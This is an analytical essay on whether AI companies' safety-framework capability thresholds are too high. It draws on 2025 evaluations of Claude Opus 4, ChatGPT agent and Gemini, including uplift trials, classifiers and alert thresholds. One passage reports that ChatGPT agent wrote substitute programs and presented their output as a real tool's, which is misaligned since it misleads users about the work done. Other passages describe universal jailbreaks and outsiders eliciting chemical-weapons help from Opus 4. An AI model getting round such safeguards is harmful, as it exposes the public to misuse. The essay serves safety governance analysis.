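Early commitments are also easier to agree on. People who expect dangerous models soon can sign the same promise as people who expect them in decades or never, because the sceptics think it will require little of them beyond some testing. Companies that wait will have to decide under pressure, with a finished model to sell. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that without thresholds fixed in advance, such decisions may become "more ad hoc". These are good reasons to commit early, but they also suggest that an early signature is weak evidence that a company will keep its promise, since some of the people who signed never expected to have to act on it. Karnofsky did not think voluntary promises would stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities,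 and he wanted regulation to replace them eventually.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same reasoning against the companies. It describes a hypothetical promise from 2020 to pause if an AI system showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done such things or come close, so companies should pause now. But nobody made that promise, and it is easy to pick conditions once you know that models have met them. Still, the post identifies a real danger in writing thresholds late, because people get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them.

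The last argument for high thresholds is that they avoid false alarms. In a longer report on how its members set thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum argues that if-then promises avoid "premature investment in safeguards" as well as delay. Its members worry about premature safeguards because useful and dangerous abilities overlap. A model that can help to discover drugs has much of the knowledge that a weapon-maker needs, so strict filters on a harmless model would obstruct biologists without protecting anyone. The burden is greater for a company that publishes its models' weights, because its only dependable safeguard may be to stop publishing them. Staff who have seen several false alarms will also trust the next alarm less and act on it more slowly.

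In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed criteria for choosing tripwires, most of which favor setting them higher. The threat must have a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. It must also remain that serious after society has had a chance to respond. Large-scale fraud may fail this test because banks would improve their fraud detection after the first incidents.

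Two of Karnofsky's criteria limit his defence of high thresholds. The capability must be one that "might emerge relatively soon", which rules out a tripwire that no foreseeable model could reach. The safeguards must also be hard to put in place. If a company can remove a risk quickly and cheaply, Karnofsky wants it to do so once the risk seems even somewhat plausible, without a tripwire. So his defence covers only hard-to-implement safeguards against capabilities that may be a few years off.

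Karnofsky also acknowledged that some of his own proposals might be too high. One of his cybersecurity tripwires is a model that could raise a moderately resourced state's hackers to the level of the best intelligence services. He called this "a high capability bar" and thought that weaker models might already pose significant risks. He noted that the companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them, but he did not fault them for it, because thorough research could have taken years while models kept improving. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued for publishing such policies early and improving them over time. That is a fair excuse for omitting the reasoning from a first draft, but it becomes weaker with each revision that still omits it.

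### How much warning a threshold gives

Suppose a company scores its models on a test of dangerous ability and sets its capability threshold 20 points above its current model's score. (All numbers here are invented.) Its models improve by 1.2 points a month, and it releases a new one every three months. The safeguards take six months to build. The test can understate a model's ability by up to 3 points.

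Models will reach the threshold after 20 ÷ 1.2 = 16.7 months, between the fifth and sixth releases. If the company waits until a model reaches the threshold to start preparing safeguards, it will start in month 18, when it tests the sixth release, and the safeguards won't be ready until month 24. It will then have to either hold back a finished model for six months while its competitors sell theirs or break its promise.

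The company avoids this by setting an alert threshold, a lower test result at which it starts building the safeguards. It subtracts two amounts from the 20 points: the progress its models will make while it builds the safeguards (6 × 1.2 = 7.2 points) and the possible test error (3 points). This puts the alert threshold 9.8 points above today's model, and the third release reaches it.

| Release | Month | Test result | Highest likely true ability | With no alert threshold | With an alert threshold at 9.8 |
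|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 6.6 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 6 | 7.2 | 10.2 | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | 9 | 10.8 | 13.8 | Passes | Trips the alert; work on safeguards begins |
| 4 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.4 | Passes | Work continues |
| 5 | 15 | 18.0 | 21.0 | Passes | Safeguards ready |
| 6 | 18 | 21.6 | 24.6 | Reaches the threshold; work on safeguards begins | Safeguards already in place |

The fifth release shows why the company has to allow for error. Its result of 18 looks safe, but its true ability could be as high as 21. An alert threshold gets the safeguards ready that same month, just in time for a release that would otherwise go ahead without them.

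Even that is slightly late if the safeguards also have to protect the model from theft during development, since an unreleased model could have passed the threshold in month 14. To be safe, the company should also subtract the 3.6 points its models can gain between tests. This lowers the alert threshold to 6.2 points, so the second release triggers the alert.

If the company raises the capability threshold from 20 points to 40, eleven releases pass before a model reaches it, but the company gets no more warning than before. Without an alert threshold, it still starts work on the safeguards when it already needs them, and with one, it still gets about six months. The need for warning is therefore a reason for a gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold, but not for a gap between today's model and the alert threshold. To justify that second gap, a company has to show that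 the models within it are harmless.

An alert threshold also depends on a forecast of progress. If the rate of progress doubles to 2.4 points a month, the second release triggers the original alert in month 6, and the third passes the capability threshold in month 9, three months before the safeguards are ready. Real companies have a harder task because models improve unevenly and tests can be wrong by much more than a known margin.

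Karnofsky's version of the defence already includes an alert. The tests companies run are usually easier than the tripwire, so he suggests leaving a "buffer" and applying the safeguards once results indicate that the tripwire is fairly near. When the easy tests are no longer reassuring, he proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test a company could run within a year or so. In biology, this might mean having a model guide an amateur through a safe laboratory project as difficult as making a weapon. If the model did well, Karnofsky thinks the company should assume the model may well have the dangerous ability and act accordingly.

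Google DeepMind's promise about its early warning tests had a loophole. As quoted in the Carnegie Endowment paper, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" if a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready. One example of an additional protocol was a more precise early warning test. So if a model reached the warning level, as one of Google's did in 2025, the company could keep its promise just by doing more testing.

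### Useful and permissive headroom

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company to have at least one tier that its model has not reached for each systemic risk the company identifies. Companies may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the main risks that the code specifies. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

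The rule supports high thresholds less than it seems to. The code requires a company to have a next threshold at all times, but it doesn't specify how far away the first one should be. A company can therefore have a low tier that its models passed long ago and still comply, as long as it has another tier above them.

It also imposes duties on signatories before their models reach a tier. They must describe in advance the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They must also run lighter tests throughout development. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin for later improvements in the model, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that fail. If they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, they must act before going any further. The company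 in the worked example would have met most of these duties with its alert threshold and a plan for its safeguards.

The defence of headroom therefore holds for a company that meets four conditions:

- It has duties below the threshold, such as regular tests and whatever precautions are cheap.
- It has an alert threshold, low enough to allow for building time and test error, and reaching it starts work on the safeguards.
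- It chooses and builds the safeguards before it needs them.
- It derives the capability threshold from a stated level of risk that it is willing to tolerate, so that other people can check whether models below the threshold are harmless enough.

A company that meets none of these conditions has permissive headroom. Its models stay below the threshold and are released, and when one does reach it, the company is no better prepared than if it had never set a threshold.

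### How the companies' frameworks scored in 2025

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on these conditions in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores run from 0%, for a framework that does not mention the subject, to 100%, and a firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored each area, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

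The table gives the overall scores and the scores for the two areas most relevant here. Risk analysis covers how companies set thresholds and decide how much risk to accept, and risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 20% |
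| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 12% |

These scores are very low partly because the standard is demanding. Nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop their methods. An AI company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score only 54%. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

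More importantly, we cannot tell from the scores whether any threshold is too high. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good. They point out that a company could score well for defining thresholds even if it set them too high to catch dangerous abilities before release. Their findings still help with the four conditions.

The companies differed most in what they promised to do below the threshold. Anthropic got 100% for test frequency because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power after which it would test again. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for testing every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Seven of the twelve got 10% or less because they had not committed to a regular schedule. Without one, a company cannot say how far its models might advance between tests, so an alert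 threshold is of little use. Anthropic had also described its ordinary security for ASL-2 models in detail, including measures for offices and suppliers, so its framework set requirements even for models that had not reached a threshold.

Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Google DeepMind's early warning tests most closely resemble the alert threshold in the worked example, apart from the loophole. OpenAI's option of starting safeguards when a model looks likely to reach High can serve the same purpose, but the timing is left to the company's judgement.

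Companies were much vaguer about the safeguards. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" for High models without committing to them, and Google DeepMind listed measures that it "may include". Anthropic mostly described the results it wanted from ASL-3 safeguards rather than the measures it would use. No company set a numerical standard for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). Companies did best on security against theft, where Amazon got 74% for nearly three pages of specifics. They did worst on plans for keeping control of a model that acts against its operators, with a median of 6%.

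This vagueness is understandable. Nobody can be sure today which safeguards will work on a future model, and a detailed promise carries legal risk now that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But a company that has not chosen its safeguards cannot know how long they will take to build, or where to set its alert threshold to allow enough time. The argument that safeguards need time is therefore weak if the company has no plan for using that time.

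Companies' actions can also differ from their written policies. Anthropic's policy was vague about ASL-3 measures, yet the company had them working by May 2025. xAI, by contrast, released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so their results may underrate a company that prepares quietly and overrate one that ignores its own policy.

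The companies scored lowest on saying how much risk they would tolerate. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. A few named the harms they had in mind, as OpenAI does in its definition of severe harm. xAI used a far lower figure than OpenAI, at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. But none of them said what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. Nor did any company show that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk below a stated limit. That gap is the most serious one for the defence of headroom, which depends on the claim that models below the threshold are harmless enough to release. As of 2025, companies had not given outsiders the means to check that claim.

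### Precursor skills and explicit risk limits

Some critics would replace these thresholds with lower ones. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, proposes using what he calls precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can do the dangerous thing. Standards bodies would break each dangerous ability into a chain of such skills. Companies would then decide which skills already pose an unacceptable risk and commit to safeguards for those. He calls these skills "penultimate redlines" because a model would cross them before reaching the final danger.

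A narrow skill is easier to test than "meaningful" help to a novice, and outsiders could more easily check whether a model has it. If every company used the same list of skills, their thresholds would mean the same thing. And if a skill really is indispensable, people could be confident that a model that fails the test for it lacks the dangerous ability.

A passed test is much weaker evidence than a failed one, because a model may have one necessary skill and lack five others. A company that applied full safeguards at the first precursor would therefore often apply them to harmless models. In virology, models overtook human experts at troubleshooting some time ago, so a threshold at the experts' level would have triggered safeguards much earlier. We do not know whether that would have prevented any harm.

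Pistillo raises practical objections to his own proposal. Researchers may not understand AI abilities well enough to say which skills lead to which dangers, and experts may never agree. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop, by which time models will have advanced. He suggests starting with the parts that experts already agree on and letting the Frontier Model Forum produce a first version. That would be quicker, but the companies would then write the first draft, when they would already be choosing which precursors trigger safeguards. Precursor skills seem better suited to alert thresholds, where a false alarm wastes some money because a company starts building safeguards too early, but does not restrict a harmless model.

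The other alternative is a risk threshold, the kind of stated limit that *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* called for. Aviation regulators set one when they choose an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that a risk threshold is most directly linked to what society cares about, but it prefers capability thresholds for now because they are easier to measure. Regulators know how often aircraft parts fail, whereas nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI.

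Karnofsky's biology tripwire shows why a risk limit is appealing and why it is difficult to apply. Suppose a model falls just below his illustrative figure and gives an attacker a 9% chance of success. If one capable attacker tries each year and nothing else stops them, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 9% a year, and the tripwire is far too high. If only one tries each century, the chance is about one in 1,100 a year, and the tripwire may be defensible. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, so whether the threshold is too high depends on how many people would try. That number can't be measured by testing the model, and experts can only estimate it very roughly.

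A risk limit would not remove that uncertainty, but it would force a company to publish its guess about the number of attackers, which critics could then dispute. It would also make clear that someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable to the people who would suffer the harm. In its report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum says this decision needs "inclusive public discourse" and cannot rest on the developers' views alone. Yet when Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had sought outside guidance on how much risk to accept, the highest score was 10%.

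## What did the precautionary decisions of 2025 show?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards because it might have reached a biology threshold, though none had determined that it had. These releases are good evidence, at least in biology, against the claim that safety frameworks never change how a model is released. They are weaker evidence about whether the thresholds were too high, because Anthropic and OpenAI left open whether their models had reached them, and Google later concluded that its model had not.

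### The logic of "cannot rule out"

Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. A rule-out test measures a skill that a dangerous model would need, so a model that fails is probably below the threshold. Passing proves little, because the model may lack other necessary skills. A rule-in test is harder and more realistic, and a model that passes it reliably has probably crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests usually involve trials with human participants, which are difficult to run, so most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

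Some models will get test scores that don't show whether they have reached a danger threshold. On one pair of virology tasks, Anthropic takes a score below 50% as a sign that a model is below ASL-3 and a score above 80% as a sign that it has reached ASL-3, so a score of 65% is inconclusive. The company can release a model with that score under ordinary safeguards if the model has to be proven dangerous, but must apply stronger safeguards if the company has to prove that the model is below the threshold. The written threshold stays the same, but switching from the first rule to the second lowers the score at which stronger safeguards begin on this test from 80% to 50%.

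Anthropic's policy requires the company to strengthen its safeguards unless it has determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. OpenAI's framework leaves more to the company's judgement.

Whether a company can rule out a danger depends on its tests as well as its model. Once models can pass the easy tests, the company can't rule out much, even for a harmless model. A precautionary designation therefore doesn't mean that the model is probably dangerous.

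### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 safeguards before it had finished testing Claude Opus 4. It had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to be sufficient, but had seen some improvement on weapons-related tasks and expected later models to come close to the threshold. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it then chose to use ASL-3 safeguards for its next frontier model even if it had not yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards working before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults.

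Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 alongside a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, which it kept at ASL-2. The table gives the biology results that best show the difference between the two models.

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's preset lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a biological weapon | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× |
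| Virology task 1, best of five tries | Below 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 |
| Virology task 2, success within five tries | Below 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.72 | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | More than 80%, or 27 of 33 |

The uplift figures come from a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, but every participant made critical errors.

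The Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for significant added risk. Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway because the result was close. The uncertainty supports that decision, since a trial with groups this small could barely distinguish an acceptable model from one that added significant risk. The threshold corresponds to a score of 70% for the Opus 4 group, and both groups' averages had a margin of 13 points either way. The uplift would be more than fivefold if the internet group's true average were 12%, the bottom of its range, and less than 1.7 times if it were 38%, the top.

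The upper line required a fivefold uplift over a control group that scored 25%, and as the post *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out, five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic replied that it used many measures and knew this one behaved oddly near its maximum. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from Epoch AI, raised the same problem and noted that Anthropic had not published its grading rubric or the highest possible score, or explained where its multiples came from. If the maximum was 100%, no model could have achieved more than a fourfold uplift over this control group, so the upper line was too high for any model to reach. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, would also have been out of reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points. This did no harm here, because Anthropic acted on the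 lower line.

Few companies had run a human uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic, though Ho and Berg also mention one for Meta's Llama 3.

Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on the first virology task. Deloitte's testers, who questioned the models over three days, found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. But Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, and no Claude model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening.

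The Sonnet 4 decision shows that Anthropic's burden of proof had limits. The model scored between the two lines on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. Anthropic placed it below ASL-3 because its uplift was lower and Deloitte's testers found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. That decision may well have been right, but it would not have satisfied a critic who wanted every doubtful result to trigger safeguards.

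Anthropic also had to rule out ASL-4, which in this area covers substantial help to state weapons programmes. A biosecurity expert spent two days testing whether Opus 4 could help specialists develop new threats, and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. On six computational biology tasks, the models were clearly below the lower threshold on four, but many of their answers passed it on the other two. Anthropic found, however, that models could score well on some tasks by looking up published results. On the separate threshold for automating AI research, all the Anthropic researchers surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level colleague's job.

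The new safeguards relied mainly on classifiers, separate AI models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous biology. Anthropic built them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's protections across many questions. It reasoned that someone making a weapon would need help for a long time, so a jailbreak that extracted a single fact mattered less. It also paid outside hackers to look for universal jailbreaks, watched forums where people might trade them, and vetted users who needed exemptions.

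Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. For example, two people had to approve access to the model's weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the required security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders.

### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

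OpenAI publicly warned on June 18, 2025, before it had used its High label, that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology (*Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, 2025). It still placed o3, its leading reasoning model, below that level. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological weapons development* (2025). He told Axios, in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), that the safeguards would need "near perfection", with human reviewers quickly catching whatever the automatic systems missed.

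OpenAI said that meeting its requirements for a High model could mean delaying a launch, limiting who could use the model or switching off features. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models below High, which gave it practice before the threshold applied. A company that reached an alert threshold would do roughly the same, though OpenAI did not tie the work to a published test score.

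OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent 29 days later. The product could do research, operate a web browser, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, but acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

On most of OpenAI's own tests, the new model was close to o3:

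- On 350 questions about fixing virology experiments, it scored no higher than earlier models. All of them, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier model but was still below the median expert's 42%.
- On questions about know-how that rarely appears in print, all the models beat a strong individual expert's 63%. None beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

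Outside testers found a bigger change in what ChatGPT agent could do with the web. SecureBio, which studies biological risks from AI, gave it ten very hard questions that required extensive literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. It was also better at identifying which actions would cause the most harm for the least effort. In a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, it got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models, but only partly succeeded. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real tool's.

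OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because an undergraduate would still need laboratory skills and judgement. Its mistakes could make a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

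OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent the High designation because the company's earlier models were already close to that threshold, and several minor improvements together could carry a model over it. This reasoning accounts for gradual progress that a company would miss if it compared each model only with the last one. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI first applied the designation to ChatGPT agent, since the results were so close that it could have made much the same case for o3.

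Nikki Teran, a consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, describes OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. OpenAI sorted biological content into three levels. It blocked direct requests for help with weapons, gave only general answers on subjects with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and allowed basic science. Automated systems checked biology conversations, and human reviewers could suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police. Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would need weeks or months of help and so would leave a detectable pattern.

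### Google's alerts

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity. The company had released it without a model card, the document that normally reports safety results, and still had not published one by April 9, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation of AI safety promises* (2025). A spokesperson told Fortune that staff had tested the model before release.

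Google DeepMind disclosed in a later technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. At the time, a model reached that level if it cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 12 challenges set at the level of an experienced professional. The company concluded that the model had not reached Cyber Uplift Level 1 but that a revised version might do so within months. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This was more than its framework strictly required, which more testing alone could have satisfied.

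In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 1, 2025), Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think, a stronger model, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1 and still met the one for cybersecurity. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through what a poorly resourced attacker would need and estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack, but did not consistently get past every major obstacle. The company could not yet tell whether the model had reached the CCL, so it added safeguards.

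Google DeepMind blocked dangerous answers, limited how much people could use the model, and had specialists review suspicious conversations. Its staff wrote a safety case, an argument that these measures dealt with the risks they had found, and an internal council reviewed it before launch. Protection against theft did not change, because the company's security already met the level that its framework required for a model that reached this CCL.

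### Evidence against the accusation

These cases are the strongest evidence against the claim that the thresholds are too high, since companies added safeguards to the launches of three major commercial models under their frameworks within about ten weeks. Opus 4 is the clearest case, because Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) confirms that in September the Opus 4 family was still the only one with these classifiers. The change was smaller at OpenAI because o3 already had early versions of the safeguards.

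All three companies took precautions without proof that their models were dangerous, so the thresholds were lower in practice than their wording suggests. A company that requires proof before it acts can keep a model below a threshold for a long time by pointing to missing evidence.

The safeguards also burden the companies and their users. Anthropic's classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Its bug bounty later paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and drew more than 100 active hackers a month, Anthropic reported in early 2026. OpenAI trained its models to withhold step-by-step laboratory guidance from the general public, although honest biologists could use it too. Neither company has given a total cost, so we can't say how heavy the burden was for businesses of this size.

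Both companies had easy ways to avoid triggering their thresholds. Anthropic could have pointed out that an uplift of 2.53 was below its limit of 2.8. OpenAI could have classified ChatGPT agent, like earlier models, as just short of High, since most of its scores had hardly changed. A company that had set its threshold high to avoid new duties would probably have made such an argument. The companies may have had other motives, since a warning about a model's dangerous abilities also advertises how capable it is, but that would not explain setting a threshold out of reach.

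Outside reviewers mostly approved of the decisions. Teran called OpenAI's use of the High label without definitive evidence an "essential" precaution and a model for the industry. Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies' biology tests and found no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic "largely justified", because the tests could not rule out the danger either. The companies accepted extra work in all three cases, although, as Ho and Berg pointed out, the prospect of such work gives companies an incentive to test too little or under-report danger.

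Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly defended the decision. He could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without its safeguards (Nolan, 2025, in Fortune).

### What critics can still say

Each company released its model as soon as it announced the designation, and none reported a delay. Someone who thinks thresholds should slow AI development can fairly object that these did not visibly slow any of the launches.

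I don't give that objection much weight on its own, because a company that prepares its safeguards in time has no reason to delay. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough to justify release. Teran praised OpenAI's plan but wanted to see how well it resisted jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access, and how quickly it would catch attackers. Anthropic's testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it could fix. If the safeguards failed in use, the thresholds would have been permissive even though the models had triggered them.

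The decisions also covered a narrow set of dangers. Anthropic's threshold includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its classifiers at first covered only biological ones. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* describes outsiders who got Opus 4 to help with chemical weapons soon after its release, and Anthropic's strongest protections did not apply to those requests. The company ran no chemical tests of its own and relied partly on the British and American governments' AI institutes for that risk.

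OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent fell below its High threshold for cybersecurity. The model could not complete either of two simulated break-ins without hints or partial solutions. Nothing suggests this finding was wrong, but it means that the mid-2025 evidence against thresholds being too high comes almost entirely from biology. Precaution may also cost companies less in biology. Few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, but many pay for help with code, so strict cybersecurity filters would probably lose more sales.

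Critics can also object that the companies chose the timing. Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 before the results were in, and OpenAI applied High to a model that resembled its predecessor. Both companies applied the label when their safeguards were ready. Outsiders can't tell from the published scores whether they were being careful or had delayed an inconvenient label until they could meet its requirements. Anthropic had less freedom than calling its decision a precaution implies, because its policy already required ASL-3 once it could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold.

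The cases give little support to the claim that companies falsely appeared cautious. Teran took the High label as a sign that OpenAI was being careful, but she based this on safeguards OpenAI had actually added. Nolan wrote that the label meant the model could give novices meaningful help, then reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this. A reader who stopped before that second point would have overestimated the model's danger more than the company's caution.

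Finally, these decisions are not evidence about companies that did not make them. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biology tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A company that doesn't test cannot claim to have ruled out any danger, but it doesn't have to act on that uncertainty unless its policy puts the burden of proof on the company.

### Did the companies confirm or withdraw their designations?

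Only Google DeepMind resolved its doubt. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the biology CCL, but gave no details of the analysis. The company also found that its newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not even reached the biology alert threshold, but the two results are not directly comparable because it had revised its framework in September. It kept the biology safeguards as a precaution.

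Gemini 3 Pro still met the alert threshold in cybersecurity. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's original set but none of 13 new ones from start to finish, and the company again concluded that the model was below the CCL.

OpenAI has kept its designation without confirming it. In its 2026 system card, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, OpenAI was still "treating" that model's launch as High in biology and chemistry, as it had with GPT-5.5.

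When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it might remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 did not need them, but it has not done so. In its risk report of early 2026, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. It had made ASL-3 the default for any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and it reserved the expensive uplift trial for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. For Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, it reused the result from Opus 4.

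This is sensible for choosing safeguards, because another trial would not have changed them. But it also gave Anthropic less reason to find out whether its models had crossed the threshold. On the virology tasks, its ASL-3 models had by then scored 0.89 and 0.912, both above the rule-in line. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.76 on the first task and stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic had also scaled back one of the original safeguards, the slower checks on completed conversations, because it had not found them useful enough.

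Better evidence would have to come from laboratories. In a small trial in 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no uplift from Claude, but the internet group did surprisingly well too, which suggests that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many experts think. The company then helped fund a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum. Ho and Berg warn that even a large trial could overstate the danger if the tasks are too easy or the laboratory is already equipped, or understate it if participants have less time and determination than a real attacker.

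## Could a model pass a threshold without the tests showing it?

Yes, a model could cross a threshold while its developer reports that it is still below it. Companies test for stand-ins, such as correct answers about laboratory work, rather than the harm a threshold describes. The tests may understate what the model can do, and the company may never have decided what score counts as dangerous. Two reviews of companies' test reports from 2025 found examples of both problems, though neither proved that a released model had crossed a threshold unnoticed.

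### From a described harm to a test score

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats a safety framework as a measurement model, the kind of tool social scientists use to estimate something they cannot observe. For example, researchers estimate a person's risk of reoffending from criminal history and drug use. Anthropic's first policy used test results in a similar way to estimate catastrophic risk and sort models into safety levels. Such an estimate has to be valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning different assessors would reach the same answer.

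If the test isn't valid, the wording of the threshold matters little. Suppose, hypothetically, that models become able to guide a novice through making a weapon when they score about 60% on a laboratory exam. A company that acts only at 80% has a higher threshold in practice than in its policy. If a model scores 70%, the company can sell it under ordinary safeguards and truthfully say that it didn't reach the preset score.

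Vague wording lets a company set that score almost anywhere. Jackson and colleagues found that cybersecurity thresholds often depend on words like "meaningful" and "material" that the companies do not define. Many also don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, so a company could test with one and miss what the other could do. OpenAI's beta framework had a rare measurable condition, which rated a model Medium if it halved the time attackers needed. Jackson and colleagues could not find out why OpenAI dropped this condition in 2025, but the most likely explanation is that OpenAI removed the whole Medium level at the same time.

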